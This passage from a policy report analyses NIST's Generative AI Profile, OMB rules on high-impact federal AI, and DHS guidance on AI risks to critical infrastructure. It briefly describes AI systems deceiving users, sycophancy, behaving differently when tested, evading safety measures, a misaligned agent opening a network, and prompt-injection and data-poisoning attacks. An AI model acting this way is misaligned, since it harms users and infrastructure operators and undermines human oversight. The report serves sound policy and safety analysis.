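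Finally, "value chain and component integration" covers the risk that a buyer cannot trace or vet components from other suppliers, such as datasets, pre-trained models and software libraries. If a company adapts another firm's model and the product starts giving bad advice, the company may not be able to tell which supplier caused the fault.

### Stage, scope, source and time scale

Risks in the same category can differ in where they start and how far they reach, so NIST also described risks along four other dimensions. The first is the stage of the system's life at which the risk arises, from design to decommissioning. The second is scope, or whether the risk exists at the level of one model, one application, or an "ecosystem" of many organizations. The third is the source, which may be the model's design and training, its inputs, its outputs, or the behavior of the people using it. The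 fourth is time scale, which distinguishes sudden harms from gradual ones.

Suppose most banks in a country screen loan applicants with the same model, an arrangement NIST called an algorithmic monoculture. Suppose also that the model underrates people with irregular incomes. The flaw arises in development, from the training data. If one bank rejects an applicant, the others probably will too, so the risk extends across the ecosystem. The harm may build up over years before anybody notices a pattern. In the list of twelve, this case would fall under bias and homogenization, but that category doesn't indicate how widely the harm reaches or how quickly it develops.

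The dimensions also cover structural risks that the categories miss. In the profile's introduction, NIST gave effects on labor markets as an example of a risk with ecosystem scope, yet none of the twelve category definitions mentions job losses.

### From a category to an action

Most of the document is tables of suggested actions, each with a code and tags for the risks it addresses. GV-1.3-003, for instance, is the third action under subcategory 1.3 of the "govern" function. Under this action, a developer should write a test plan and a response policy before developing a highly capable model, and check periodically whether the model "may misuse CBRN information or capabilities" or cyberattack skills. The wording describes misuse by the model itself, but NIST presumably meant that the model could help malicious people, since the category's description is about them.

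A developer that followed the CBRN tag through the tables would do roughly the following:

1. Before training, it would plan its tests, study likely threats, and decide how it would halt development if the risk became unacceptable.
2. While preparing the data, it would look for weapons information and remove it where appropriate.
3. Before release, it would set minimum standards for approval, check how the model handles requests for help with weapons, and test whether users can get around the safeguards.
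4. After release, it would keep monitoring the model, and reassess the risks if it adapted the model to a new field.

NIST also suggested involving national security professionals and protecting whistleblowers who report a well-substantiated danger to the public. But it set no standard for passing any of the tests, so two companies could get the same alarming result and both follow the profile, even if one canceled its model and the other released its own.

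### How much models help with weapons

In July 2024 NIST reported that language models gave "minimal assistance beyond traditional search engine queries" to someone planning a biological attack. NTIA reached much the same conclusion that month. One study NIST drew on, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024) by Mouton, Lucas and Guest of the research organization RAND, had teams plan a mock attack, some with only the internet and others with a language model as well. Experts found no statistically significant difference in how workable the two groups' plans were.

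Like NTIA, NIST noted that an attacker would still need more than information. But it warned that specialized biological design tools, trained on data such as protein structures, might help with design in ways that chatbots could not. The profile's finding covered models from 2023 and early 2024 and is now out of date.

The evidence about models' knowledge changed first. In *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), Götting and colleagues wrote 322 questions about practical problems in virus laboratories that researchers usually learn to solve through hands-on lab work. Expert virologists with internet access averaged about 22 percent on questions matched to their specialties. OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44 percent and did better than 94 percent of the experts. These results weakened one of the main reasons for reassurance in 2024, which was that models could repeat textbooks but lacked practical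 know-how.

Companies changed their judgments soon afterwards. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would meaningfully help people with basic technical training build a weapon. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent two months later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* noted that several developers had added safeguards in 2025 for this reason. These precautions do not prove that a novice could build a weapon.

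*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), by researchers at the nonprofit Active Site, provides better evidence on that point. The researchers gave 153 novices laboratory tasks that together modeled the steps of producing a virus. About 5 percent of those with language models completed the core sequence, compared with about 7 percent of those with only the internet, and the difference was not statistically significant. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. So few people in either group finished the core sequence that the trial could easily have missed a real effect, and the models it tested were more than a year old by December 2026.

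NIST's phrase "minimal assistance" therefore no longer describes the knowledge that models can provide. It is less clear how much they help an untrained person do the physical work, and the one large trial is not enough to determine this for current models.

### What changed between the draft and the final text

NIST listed twelve categories of risk in both its April 2024 draft and its July version, but it rewrote several of them in between. *NIST AI RMF Generative AI Use Case Profiles* (2024), a guide from Holistic AI, which sells AI governance software, gives the draft definitions.

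| Subject | Draft, April 2024 | Final text, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Information | Information or design capabilities |
| Hateful content | Grouped with bias | Grouped with dangerous and violent content |
| Data privacy | Leakage, disclosure and de-anonymization | Unauthorized use added |
| Intellectual property | Included "related economic or ethical impacts" | Those impacts removed, note on fair use added |
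| Human-AI configuration | Included misaligned goals, deceptive behavior by AI systems, and misuse by people | All three removed |

The last row matters most for catastrophic risk. In the draft, human-AI configuration included "misalignment or misspecification of goals and/or desired outcomes" and "deceptive or obfuscating behaviors by AI systems", whether these behaviors came from the system's programming or from its anticipation of what humans would approve. NIST deleted both phrases and kept the parts about human psychology, such as over-reliance and emotional entanglement, so the category now covers mainly the human side of the relationship.

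A few traces of the old wording remain in the final text. NIST writes in an appendix that acceptable use policies can reduce "misalignment between systems and users", and one recommended action is to check that a system's decisions match its intended purpose. Under confabulation, NIST notes that a model might falsely claim to be human, and calls the deception of people by language models an emerging area of study. A footnote still groups human-AI configuration with misuse by humans, which fit the draft definition but makes little sense under the new one.

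During the comment period, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California organization concerned with smarter-than-human AI, had asked for the opposite change. MIRI's *Comments on NIST AI 600-1, AI RMF* (2024) proposed moving misalignment out of human-AI configuration and into a thirteenth category, which would cover unwanted pursuit of goals, deception, manipulation and power-seeking. MIRI argued that misalignment needs its own tests and precautions, and that it can arise without any human interacting with the system. NIST took misalignment out of human-AI configuration but did not create the thirteenth category.

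Yet some of the final actions closely resemble MIRI's proposals. MIRI wanted protocols to ensure that people could deactivate a system when necessary, "even in the face of strong incentives to the contrary". The final text includes a nearly identical action but omits the words about incentives. Two other actions also nearly match MIRI's wording. They call for organizations to review regularly why they first judged a system safe, and to set up warnings for when someone uses it in a new field. NIST thanked commenters only as a group, so the origin of the wording is not certain.

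NIST probably borrowed one action from MIRI, but its wording changed the meaning. MIRI suggested regularly testing a system "for its ability to circumvent security and safety measures", meaning that the AI itself gets around the safeguards. NIST's action is to evaluate the system's "vulnerabilities to possible circumvention of safety measures", which most naturally describes a person getting around them. To test for the danger MIRI described, a tester would give the model a task and see whether it disables or evades a restriction that stands in its way, without anyone asking it to. To test for the one in NIST's wording, a tester would try to trick the model into helping with something forbidden.

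### A flat list without loss of control

NIST listed the twelve risks alphabetically and did not rank them by importance. It also did not estimate the likelihood or severity of any of them, even though it defined risk as a combination of the two.

There are good reasons not to rank the risks. The worst risk depends on the organization. A hospital should worry about confabulated patient records, and the maker of an image generator about sexual abuse imagery. NIST also lacked the data for a ranking. It described the science of measuring AI as immature, and nobody in 2024 could have given a reliable probability for an AI-assisted biological attack. A group of 2,500 people would also probably have found it easier to agree on a list than on an order. NIST instead told organizations to keep their own updated hierarchy of risks, and suggested that they match their spending to the likelihood and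 severity of the harms.

An unranked list gives a company little help in deciding what to do first, and a small firm faced with 200 suggestions may choose the cheapest. The number of actions under each heading does not indicate priority either. About 70 are tagged for information integrity, about 30 for CBRN weapons, and four for environmental impacts. The first figure is large largely because the working group's brief included content provenance, which covers methods such as watermarking.

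NIST could have indicated severity without estimating probabilities, for instance by marking the risks that might kill many people or cause irreversible damage. It came close in one action, which advises organizations to reconsider how much risk they accept where "large-scale risks could occur". But the tables identify those risks only through that action's tags, which are CBRN weapons, information integrity and dangerous content.

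NIST's omission of loss of control is harder to defend. The most likely reason is its stated rule against speculative risks, and MIRI itself conceded that the systems of 2024 lacked many of the abilities that would make misalignment seriously dangerous. But NIST did not apply the rule evenly. Its description of the CBRN risk begins "In the future", and it acknowledged that existing tools lacked some of the capabilities it described. If NIST could list a catastrophic risk on poor evidence because the stakes were high, it could have listed loss of control for the same reason.

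The rule also does not explain the deletion of deceptive behavior. MIRI pointed to sycophancy, in which a model tells users what it expects them to want to hear. Researchers had already documented sycophancy in leading models, and it almost exactly fits the draft's phrase about behavior based on anticipated human approval.

Loss of control did appear in the sources that NIST consulted. In a footnote, NIST offered an optional grouping of its twelve risks into malfunctions, misuse and systemic risks, adapted from an interim version of the *International AI Safety Report*. The interim report listed loss of control as a malfunction and labor market disruption as a systemic risk. NIST's grouping omits both because it uses the report's headings to sort only NIST's own twelve categories.

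A defender of the list could reply that it covers the consequences of misalignment under other categories. If an AI agent broke into a computer system against its developer's wishes, the damage would fall under information security. The profile's actions also include ways to shut a system down, criteria for when to do so, and plans to halt development, all of which would be useful regardless of why the system was dangerous.

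The reply is more convincing for emergency measures than for testing. Someone responsible for information security will look for outside hackers and for users who try to misuse the system, but the profile gives that person no reason to check whether the model behaves differently when it detects a test. MIRI had proposed evaluating this, along with exercises that treat the system itself as an adversary, but neither proposal appears among the final actions. NIST also did not adopt MIRI's proposal that developers of systems capable of large-scale harm first make a positive case, with evidence, that continuing is safe.

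### Standing in 2026

In June 2026, seventeen months after President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* web page still listed the July 2024 version of the profile as the companion for generative AI. NIST also announced there that it was working on another profile, for critical infrastructure.

The profile is voluntary under federal law, but Texas has given it some legal weight. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, offers a defense to companies that discover their own violations through an internal review, if they substantially comply with the latest version of the Generative AI Profile or another recognized risk management framework. Texas companies therefore have a reason to document their work under the profile's twelve categories.

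The profile's future depends on its parent framework, which NIST is revising. The White House has told NIST to remove certain subjects from the framework, including misinformation, which the profile covers under information integrity. The instruction does not mention the profile. But the code for each action in the profile refers to a numbered part of the 2023 framework, so if NIST reorganizes those parts, it will have to renumber the profile's tables.

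## White House budget office rules: rights-impacting, safety-impacting and high-impact uses

NIST's Generative AI Profile is voluntary for companies, but federal agencies must follow OMB's rules for the government's own AI. OMB classifies AI by its use, so a model's power makes almost no difference. OMB specified that no model is too simple or too small to count as AI, but it excluded software that only follows rules written by people.

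### The two categories of 2024

OMB issued the first version, M-24-10, on 28 March 2024. Under this memorandum, AI was "rights-impacting" if its output served as "a principal basis" for a decision or action about a specific person or organization, with a legal, material, binding or similarly significant effect on that party's:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- equal opportunities, for example in education, housing, credit or employment
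- access to critical government resources or services, such as healthcare

AI was "safety-impacting" if its output "produces an action or serves as a principal basis for a decision" that could significantly affect the safety of:

- human life or well-being, including mental health
- the climate or environment
- critical infrastructure, including voting systems
- strategic assets, such as high-value property and classified information

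OMB did not define "principal basis". The "a" in "a principal basis" suggests that a decision can have several, so the AI need not be the only reason for it. If doctors at a veterans' hospital normally follow a program's reading of an X-ray, that reading is probably a principal basis for the treatment, but the output of a program that only finds the patient's old records probably is not.

OMB listed 28 groups of purposes for which it presumed AI to be safety-impacting (14) or rights-impacting (14). The safety list included moving vehicles, controlling nuclear reactors, dams and electrical grids, and deciding whether to call first responders. The rights list included identifying criminal suspects, assessing asylum seekers, detecting emotions or deception, catching students who cheat, and matching children with adoptive parents. The presumption applied whenever AI would "control or significantly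 influence" the outcome, a lower threshold than "principal basis". Only the agency's chief AI officer could set the presumption aside, after a written risk assessment of the particular system, and the officer had to tell OMB within 30 days.

For rights-impacting or safety-impacting AI, an agency had to write an impact assessment, test the system in realistic conditions, and have someone outside the development team review the results. The agency could not use the AI unless its benefits meaningfully outweighed the risks. Once the system was running, the agency had to monitor it, review its risks at least once a year, respond to new risks, and train its operators. It also had to identify any actions the AI could not take without extra human oversight, and describe the system to the public in plain language.

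Agencies using rights-impacting AI also had to look for significant differences in performance between demographic groups, consult affected communities, and notify people when AI led to a decision against them. Where practicable, those people could appeal to a human or opt out of the AI.

Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to comply or stop using the AI, unless OMB granted an extension of up to a year or their chief AI officer waived a requirement. The rules did not cover AI inside national security systems, such as weapons or intelligence networks, and the practices did not bind intelligence agencies. Other policies govern those systems, including the list of prohibited military uses in the national security memoranda.

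### What changed in 2025

In M-25-21, Vought merged the rights-impacting and safety-impacting categories into a single "high-impact" category. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on any of the interests in the table's second and third rows.

| | M-24-10, March 2024 | M-25-21, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
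| Test | Principal basis for a decision; for safety, also output that "produces an action" | Principal basis for a decision or action |
| Rights | Civil rights, liberties and privacy; equal opportunities; critical services | Civil rights, liberties and privacy; access to education, housing, credit, jobs and other programs; critical services |
| Safety | Life and well-being, environment, critical infrastructure including voting systems, strategic assets | Health and safety, critical infrastructure, public safety, strategic assets |
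| Presumed uses | 28 entries in two lists | 15 entries in one list |
| When the presumption applies | AI controls or significantly influences the outcome | AI is a principal basis for the outcome |
| Who can set it aside | Chief AI officer, who reports to OMB within 30 days | An appropriate official, who notifies the chief AI officer in writing |
| Required practices | Nine, plus six for rights-impacting AI | Seven |
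| Independent review | A separate practice | Part of the impact assessment |
| Discrimination | Test for disparities between groups and mitigate them | Describe data on protected classes and any planned mitigation |
| Notice of an adverse decision | Yes, for rights-impacting AI | No |
| Human review and appeal | Where practicable, for rights-impacting AI | When appropriate, for all high-impact AI |
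| Opting out | Where practicable, for rights-impacting AI | Only in pilots, when possible |
| Public input | Consult affected communities | Let users and the public submit feedback, where appropriate |
| Pilots | No general exemption | Exempt if small, short and certified by the chief AI officer |
| Deadline | 1 December 2024, with extensions | 3 April 2026, without extensions |
| Waivers | By the chief AI officer | By the chief AI officer |
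| National security systems | Excluded | Excluded |

Much of the earlier policy survived. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* notes that the Trump administration kept the governance boards, the public inventories and the chief AI officers, whom at least 57 agencies had appointed by July 2024. Vought also added requirements that the impact assessment analyze costs and that a named person sign to accept the risk.

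The list of presumed uses no longer includes elections, industrial pollution, emotion detection, imitation of a person's voice, school discipline, tenant screening or child protection. Some of these could still meet the general definition, which covers education and civil rights, but agencies now have to identify those cases themselves.

The new wording of the presumption may matter more than the shorter list. In 2024, the presumption covered AI that merely influenced a sensitive decision, and the agency then had to justify an exemption. Under M-25-21, a listed use is presumptively high-impact only if the AI serves as a principal basis for the decision, which agencies find hard to judge. The list still identifies serious subjects, but it no longer helps an agency decide how much reliance on AI is too much.

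### A fraud detector under both memoranda

Suppose an agency receives a million benefit claims a year, of which 1 percent are fraudulent. It buys a model that flags 80 percent of the fraudulent claims and 2 percent of the honest ones. The model flags 8,000 fraudulent claims and 19,800 honest ones, so about 71 percent of the flagged claims are honest. The agency freezes payment on each flagged claim until an investigator reviews it.

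Under M-24-10, this model was presumptively rights-impacting, because OMB's list included detecting fraud against government services. The agency would have had to do the following:

1. Before launch, it would write the impact assessment, test the model on realistic claims and obtain an independent review.
2. It would compare error rates between groups. If the model wrongly flagged disabled claimants far more often than others, the agency would have to reduce the disparity, and stop using the model for decisions if it could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination.
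3. It would seek outside views. OMB used benefits fraud as its own example here: an agency need not consult the person it is investigating, but should consider consulting civil society groups or academics.
4. After launch, it would notify claimants whom the AI had led it to treat as fraudulent, and explain how to appeal. It could delay the notice during an active investigation.

The agency would not have had to let claimants opt out, since OMB exempted AI used solely to fight fraud.

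The model is also high-impact under M-25-21, because fraud detection is still on the list and a flag that freezes a payment is a principal basis for the freeze. The agency must still test the model, assess its impact, monitor it, train the investigators, provide human oversight, offer appeals where appropriate and accept feedback. It doesn't have to tell claimants that AI was involved, although people who don't know about a model are unlikely to challenge its errors. The agency could also begin with a pilot in one state, which would be exempt from the mandatory practices. A pilot must let people opt in or out "when possible", but the agency would surely argue that suspected fraudsters cannot have that choice.

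A flag might instead freeze nothing and only move the claim to the top of an investigator's pile. Under the 2024 rules, the model would still have significantly influenced who was investigated, so the presumption would have held unless the chief AI officer set it aside. Under M-25-21, an official can conclude that the investigator's findings are the real basis for any penalty and inform the chief AI officer in writing. The agency could then skip all seven practices, even though the model would still cause 19,800 honest people to be investigated.

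### What the inventories show

Agencies publish annual inventories of their AI uses, but these leave out the Defense Department and intelligence agencies. MeriTalk's *Feds Double AI Use Cases in 2024 to 1700* gives details of the first 2024 release, and GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives the totals for 2024 and 2025.

| | 2024, first release | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
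| Agencies reporting | 37 | 56 |
| Total uses | 1,757 | 3,611 |
| Rights- or safety-impacting (2024), high-impact (2025) | 227 (13 percent) | 445 (12 percent) |
| Uses with extensions | 206 | Extensions no longer available |

Agencies therefore had more time to comply for nine in ten of the sensitive uses in the first 2024 release. They most often asked to delay independent evaluations, impact assessments and the mitigation of new risks, which are the steps most likely to reveal a reason to stop using the AI.

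The 2024 figures later grew. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* gives a growth rate that implies a final 2024 total of about 2,100 uses, and puts the rights- or safety-impacting share at roughly 16 percent, or about 340. On those figures, the number of sensitive uses rose in 2025 while their share fell. The comparison is rough because agencies also changed what they counted. NASA, for example, went from 18 uses to 425 mainly by reporting research projects it had previously left out.

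The totals also include planned, pilot and retired systems. Veterans Affairs listed 215 high-impact uses, nearly half the government's total, but in April 2026 it reported on the required safeguards for only the 90 it had deployed.

Agencies put 110 uses in a separate class, presumed high-impact but judged not to be. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that agencies relied on the "principal basis" test for many of these, and called the test "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who had worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, thought it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. That test would be easier to apply, but it would cover any search tool that an official consults. The wording of the 2024 presumption, "significantly influence", was a sensible middle course between the two tests.

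### Compliance and its limits

When the AI risk management deadline arrived in April 2026, some agencies complied, while others reclassified systems as not high-impact. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that the Environmental Protection Agency did this for a records system and the Energy Department for two Microsoft Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Homeland Security, Justice, and Health and Human Services were among the departments that had not posted updates. Homeland Security was running an app it classed as high-impact, Mobile Fortify, which identifies people from photographs that agents take of them.

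Waivers were rare. The one that FedScoop described covered a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which did not need a waiver because the Energy Department had classed it as not high-impact. Waivers may become more common. OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* gives agencies a sample justification for one. In October 2026, Homeland Security let its chief AI officer waive any requirement in the department's own AI directive, including the bans on certain uses, according to FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026). The department would still need to meet OMB's conditions before waiving one of OMB's practices.

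The public has limited means of checking any of this. *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) argued that Homeland Security and its immigration enforcement agency had not met even the Trump administration's minimal standards for disclosure. Human oversight also takes staff. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reported that assessment from an information technology official at the Agriculture Department. Such cuts weaken the case for exempting a system because an official reviews its output. In the benefits example, investigators would have 27,800 flagged claims to examine, and the fewer investigators there are, the more the outcomes will depend on the model's score.

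### Contract terms for "unbiased AI"

On 11 December 2025, OMB issued M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, to carry out President Trump's order against "woke AI". Unlike OMB's rules for high-impact uses, the memo applies to every large language model an agency buys, whatever the agency uses it for, and it sets two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" forbids developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

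Agencies must write these principles into new contracts, and should add them to existing ones where practicable, at the latest before extending a contract. They had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report violations. At a minimum, an agency must ask the vendor for:

- its acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which summarizes training, known risks and test results
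- guides for users
- a way to report bad outputs

For more sensitive uses, such as a public chatbot, the agency can also ask about the model's hidden instructions, its content filters, the results of bias tests, and any changes the vendor made to satisfy foreign regulators. The agency should make compliance with the relevant terms a condition of payment, so that it can end the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. National security systems are exempt, though OMB encourages agencies to apply the principles to them too. The memorandum expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

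Hickok (2026) criticized OMB for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for scrutinizing existing contracts too weakly. The first criticism is hard to rebut, since much of the evidence comes from documents the developer wrote. Purchasing rules are still developing. Will (2026) reported that the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, had issued an AI policy for new contracts that took effect immediately, ahead of formal rulemaking.

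Under M-26-04, agencies may incidentally learn about catastrophic risks, because a model card may report tests for weapons knowledge or deception. But OMB did not tell agencies to look for such results or act on them. The memorandum allows agencies to end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct political bias, but not on the grounds that its model helps people make weapons.

### Power grids and hazardous materials

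OMB's categories cover some uses of AI that could kill many people. Both memoranda list the safety-critical functions of infrastructure and the design and development of hazardous chemicals and biological agents. If the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation that runs nuclear reactors, wanted AI to control a cooling system, it would have to test the AI first, monitor it and, where practicable, install a fail-safe that limits the damage if the AI goes wrong. These precautions would help whether a software error, a hacker or a misaligned model caused the problem.

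However, the rules do not cover many of the most dangerous settings. OMB has no authority over the private companies that own most American power plants. Both memoranda exclude AI that agencies use for basic or applied research, unless the research aims to develop an AI application for the agency. A federal biologist who uses a model to study how a virus spreads between hosts may therefore fall outside the rules, even though biological agents are on the list. The legal definition of an agency also excludes contractor-operated government laboratories, including those that do defense research, although the Energy Department has included some of them in its inventory.

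Even where the rules apply, the required tests cover only the agency's intended use of the AI. For the cooling system, testers would check whether the AI keeps the reactor at a safe temperature, but they would not have to check whether the same model could help a terrorist or behave differently when unobserved. Both memoranda acknowledge that an AI's output may "lower the barrier for people to take intentional and harmful actions", wording that resembles Executive Order 14110. But OMB listed this as one way risks may arise and did not require a test for it.

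Only one provision of M-24-10 addressed capable models themselves rather than particular uses. It encouraged agencies to require safeguards and red-team results in contracts for generative AI, "particularly for dual-use foundation models", and listed deceptive outputs among the things to test for. Vought left this recommendation out of M-25-21.

### Agents without a single use

Classifying AI by use is harder when a system can be used for many different things. For the inventories, OMB defined a use case as a "specific scenario" in which an agency develops, buys or uses AI. That definition works well for a fraud detector but badly for general-purpose systems, which have spread quickly. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, found that generative AI uses at 11 agencies rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. Eric Ueland, OMB's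 deputy director for management, said that in 2025 more than three quarters of the large agencies had given at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees.

Suppose an agency gives its technical staff an AI agent that can sort email, write code and manage network security. All three tasks are among 20 common uses that an agency may report collectively, with one entry for many offices. The combination may be dangerous even if each task looks harmless by itself. An indirect prompt injection in an email could lead the agent to open the network to intruders. A misaligned agent could do the same without an attacker. If the network controlled a dam, the agency would have to treat that use as high-impact and report it separately, but only if someone had foreseen the connection.

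M-25-21 required agencies to write a policy on generative AI with adequate safeguards and oversight, whether or not a use is high-impact. The impact assessment for a high-impact system must also set out when to reassess the system after a significant modification, including a major change in its purpose. But a user can give an agent a new purpose by typing a new request, without modifying the system.

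The Energy Department's reversal over Copilot shows why general assistants are hard to classify. If the department calls an assistant high-impact, it must test it for countless possible tasks, most of them trivial, but calling it low-impact exempts the dangerous tasks from that testing too. An alternative would be to classify an agent by its permissions, such as which files it can read, which systems it can change and what it can do without approval. An agency knows these before it switches the agent on, but the 2025 inventory form had no field for them.

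## Homeland Security: AI risks to critical infrastructure

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) advises the companies and local governments that run most of the country's power plants, water systems and hospitals. OMB's rules do not cover these operators. On 29 April 2024, DHS released voluntary safety and security guidelines that sort AI risks by cause (DHS, 2024). The guidelines cover all 16 sectors that federal policy treats as critical infrastructure, from dams and farming to banks and nuclear reactors. By law, infrastructure is critical if losing it would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health or safety.

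### Attacks using AI, attacks on AI, and failures

The guidelines divide the risks into attacks using AI, attacks targeting AI systems, and failures in AI design and implementation. *Security Snippets*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists most of the subtypes.

Attacks using AI are physical attacks or cyberattacks that people plan, automate or enlarge with the technology. A criminal targeting a power grid might clone a supervisor's voice and trick a control-room employee into revealing a password, which is a form of social engineering. Autonomous malware might spread through the utility's network and select targets without human direction. AI might also help an attacker insert malicious code into software that many utilities buy, steal the design of a turbine, or guide pilotless drones to a substation.

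Some attacks target the AI systems that infrastructure operators use. Suppose a water plant uses a model to detect contamination. An attacker could corrupt the sensor records in its training data so that the model learns to treat contaminated water as normal. In an evasion attack, the attacker disguises the live readings instead of changing the model. Attackers could also overload the system until it stops responding, reconstruct private training data from the model's answers (inversion), or copy the model by querying it many times (extraction).

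Failures in design and implementation can occur without an attack. For example, a hospital might buy software that warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The software is brittle if it works on the patients in its training data but fails on patients who differ from them. It may also be statistically biased against groups who rarely appear in that data. Nurses may rely on it too much and stop checking patients themselves, or too little and ignore correct warnings. The hospital may neglect its maintenance, or a component from a supplier may be faulty. Reed's *Inside the DHS's AI security guidelines for critical infrastructure* also lists inscrutability, which means staff can't tell why the software raised an alarm, and autonomy, which presumably refers to systems that act with too little human control.

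The Energy Department sorted the same kinds of risk into four categories, according to Dark Reading's *Feds*: unintentional failures, attacks against AI, hostile uses of AI, and compromise of the AI supply chain. DHS divides supply chain problems among its other categories. A criminal who uses AI to tamper with a supplier's software is carrying out an attack using AI, while a buyer who fails to check the software has a design failure. The Energy Department's version is more convenient for a purchasing officer, who has to vet the supplier in either case.

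### How the categories came about

Executive Order 14110 gave the agencies responsible for each infrastructure sector 90 days to assess that sector's AI risks. The Environmental Protection Agency, for instance, is responsible for water, and the Treasury for banking. Nine agencies sent the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) 17 assessments in January 2024, one for each sector and one for elections. CISA, the DHS agency for infrastructure security, compared them, and DHS based its guidelines on the comparison.

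GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) shows that CISA sent the agencies a preliminary version of all three categories in December 2023, before the assessments, to help them prepare. The assessments therefore showed that agencies could use the categories, but they were a weak test of whether the list was complete, because an agency with a few weeks to fill in a template with three headings is unlikely to propose a fourth.

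The agencies found more than 150 beneficial uses of AI, which CISA sorted into ten groups such as forecasting, physical security and customer service. Most involved predictive AI, and companies had mainly adopted it for work they had already partly automated, according to Industrial Cyber's *US DHS delivers safety and security guidelines to secure critical infrastructure*. The department expected generative AI to change this in later assessments. A scheme designed for software that predicts when a pump will fail may work less well for an agent that can also order the repair.

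For remedies, DHS followed the govern, map, measure and manage functions of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework.

### Risks without likelihoods

GAO compared the 17 assessments with six steps that it had drawn from federal guidance on assessing risk.

| Step | Fully completed | The rest |
|---|---|---|
| Document the method | 15 | 2 in part |
| Identify uses of AI | 17 | None |
| Identify potential risks | 0 | 16 in part, 1 not at all |
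| Evaluate the level of risk | 0 | No assessment measured both likelihood and magnitude |
| Identify remedies | 16 | 1 not at all |
| Match remedies to risks | 0 | 7 in part, 10 not at all |

Most assessments described threats, weaknesses and possible damage, but only one estimated how likely any of it was. None combined likelihood with magnitude, although NIST defines risk as that combination. Without a level of risk, the agencies had little basis for matching remedies to risks. One assessment mentioned "multiple strategies" for keeping networks reliable but named none.

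A simple example with invented figures shows why the missing estimates matter. A water utility uses AI to schedule its pumps and to control the chemicals it adds. A scheduling failure would cost $100,000 and has a one in two chance of happening each year, so the average loss is $50,000 a year. A chemical failure would cost $200 million. If its yearly chance is one in 1,000, the average loss is $200,000, and the utility should start with the chemicals. If the chance is one in 100,000, the average is only $2,000, and the pumps come first. (The utility may still care more about the chemicals than these averages suggest, because money does not bring back people it has poisoned.)

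The agencies blamed the 90-day deadline and the speed at which AI was changing. DHS's template had not asked for likelihoods either. CISA officials added that there was little historical data. That is a fair point, especially about attacks, whose likelihood depends on what attackers decide to do, but an agency can still rank risks roughly or give a wide range. CISA's revised template of August 2024 asked for percentages or rankings, though GAO found that it still did not fully cover likelihood.

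GAO recommended that DHS fix the guidance quickly. DHS agreed and promised to finish by 31 March 2025. In February 2026 the recommendation was still open, and GAO gave a new completion date of 31 March 2027. DHS attributed the delay to a government-wide review of infrastructure policy that President Trump had ordered in March 2025, which paused a Biden directive on protecting infrastructure.

### Duties for each actor

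On 14 November 2024, DHS published a *Roles and Responsibilities Framework* that sets out who should do what about these risks. DHS wrote it with its AI Safety and Security Board, which had 23 members from AI companies, chipmakers, government and civil society. The board had found that every layer of the supply chain needed clear guidance, according to the Homeland Security Digital Library's *Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure*.

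The framework assigns voluntary duties to five groups, which the law firm Baker McKenzie summarized. If a hospital uses AI to decide which emergency patients to see first, the duties would fall roughly as follows:

- **Cloud provider:** vet hardware and software suppliers, guard the datacenter and watch for unusual activity.
- **AI developer:** control access to the model, test it, evaluate its "alignment with human-centric values" and support independent assessments.
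- **Hospital:** protect patients' data, provide human oversight, train staff and include AI failures in its emergency plans.
- **Civil society:** help develop standards and do research, including on how to test AI for use in infrastructure.
- **Government:** respond to emergencies, fund basic safety research and advance good practice through law.

This division helps when a product fails and nobody can tell which supplier is responsible, a problem NIST had listed in its Generative AI Profile. If the triage software starts ranking patients wrongly after an update, the hospital can cite the developer's duty to test it, and the developer can cite the hospital's duty to monitor it. Neither can enforce the other's duty unless it is in a contract between them.

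The framework also ranks risks by how far the damage spreads. Asset-level risks affect one operator, such as when a flawed system cuts off a town's water. Sector risks affect a whole industry, such as energy, and include the use of AI to target elections. Systemic risks spread between industries, such as when a cyberattack on information technology stops hospitals and banks from working. DHS also put environmental harm from the growth of AI at this level. Nationally significant risks include widespread effects on safety or rights, and significant AI help in making or using conventional or CBRN weapons.

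This was the first time the department's infrastructure guidance had separated the worst outcomes from the rest, which NIST's alphabetical list never did. But the ranking is based only on magnitude. CISA officials told GAO that the framework did not address likelihood, so the main gap in the sector assessments remained.

### The report on chemical and biological threats

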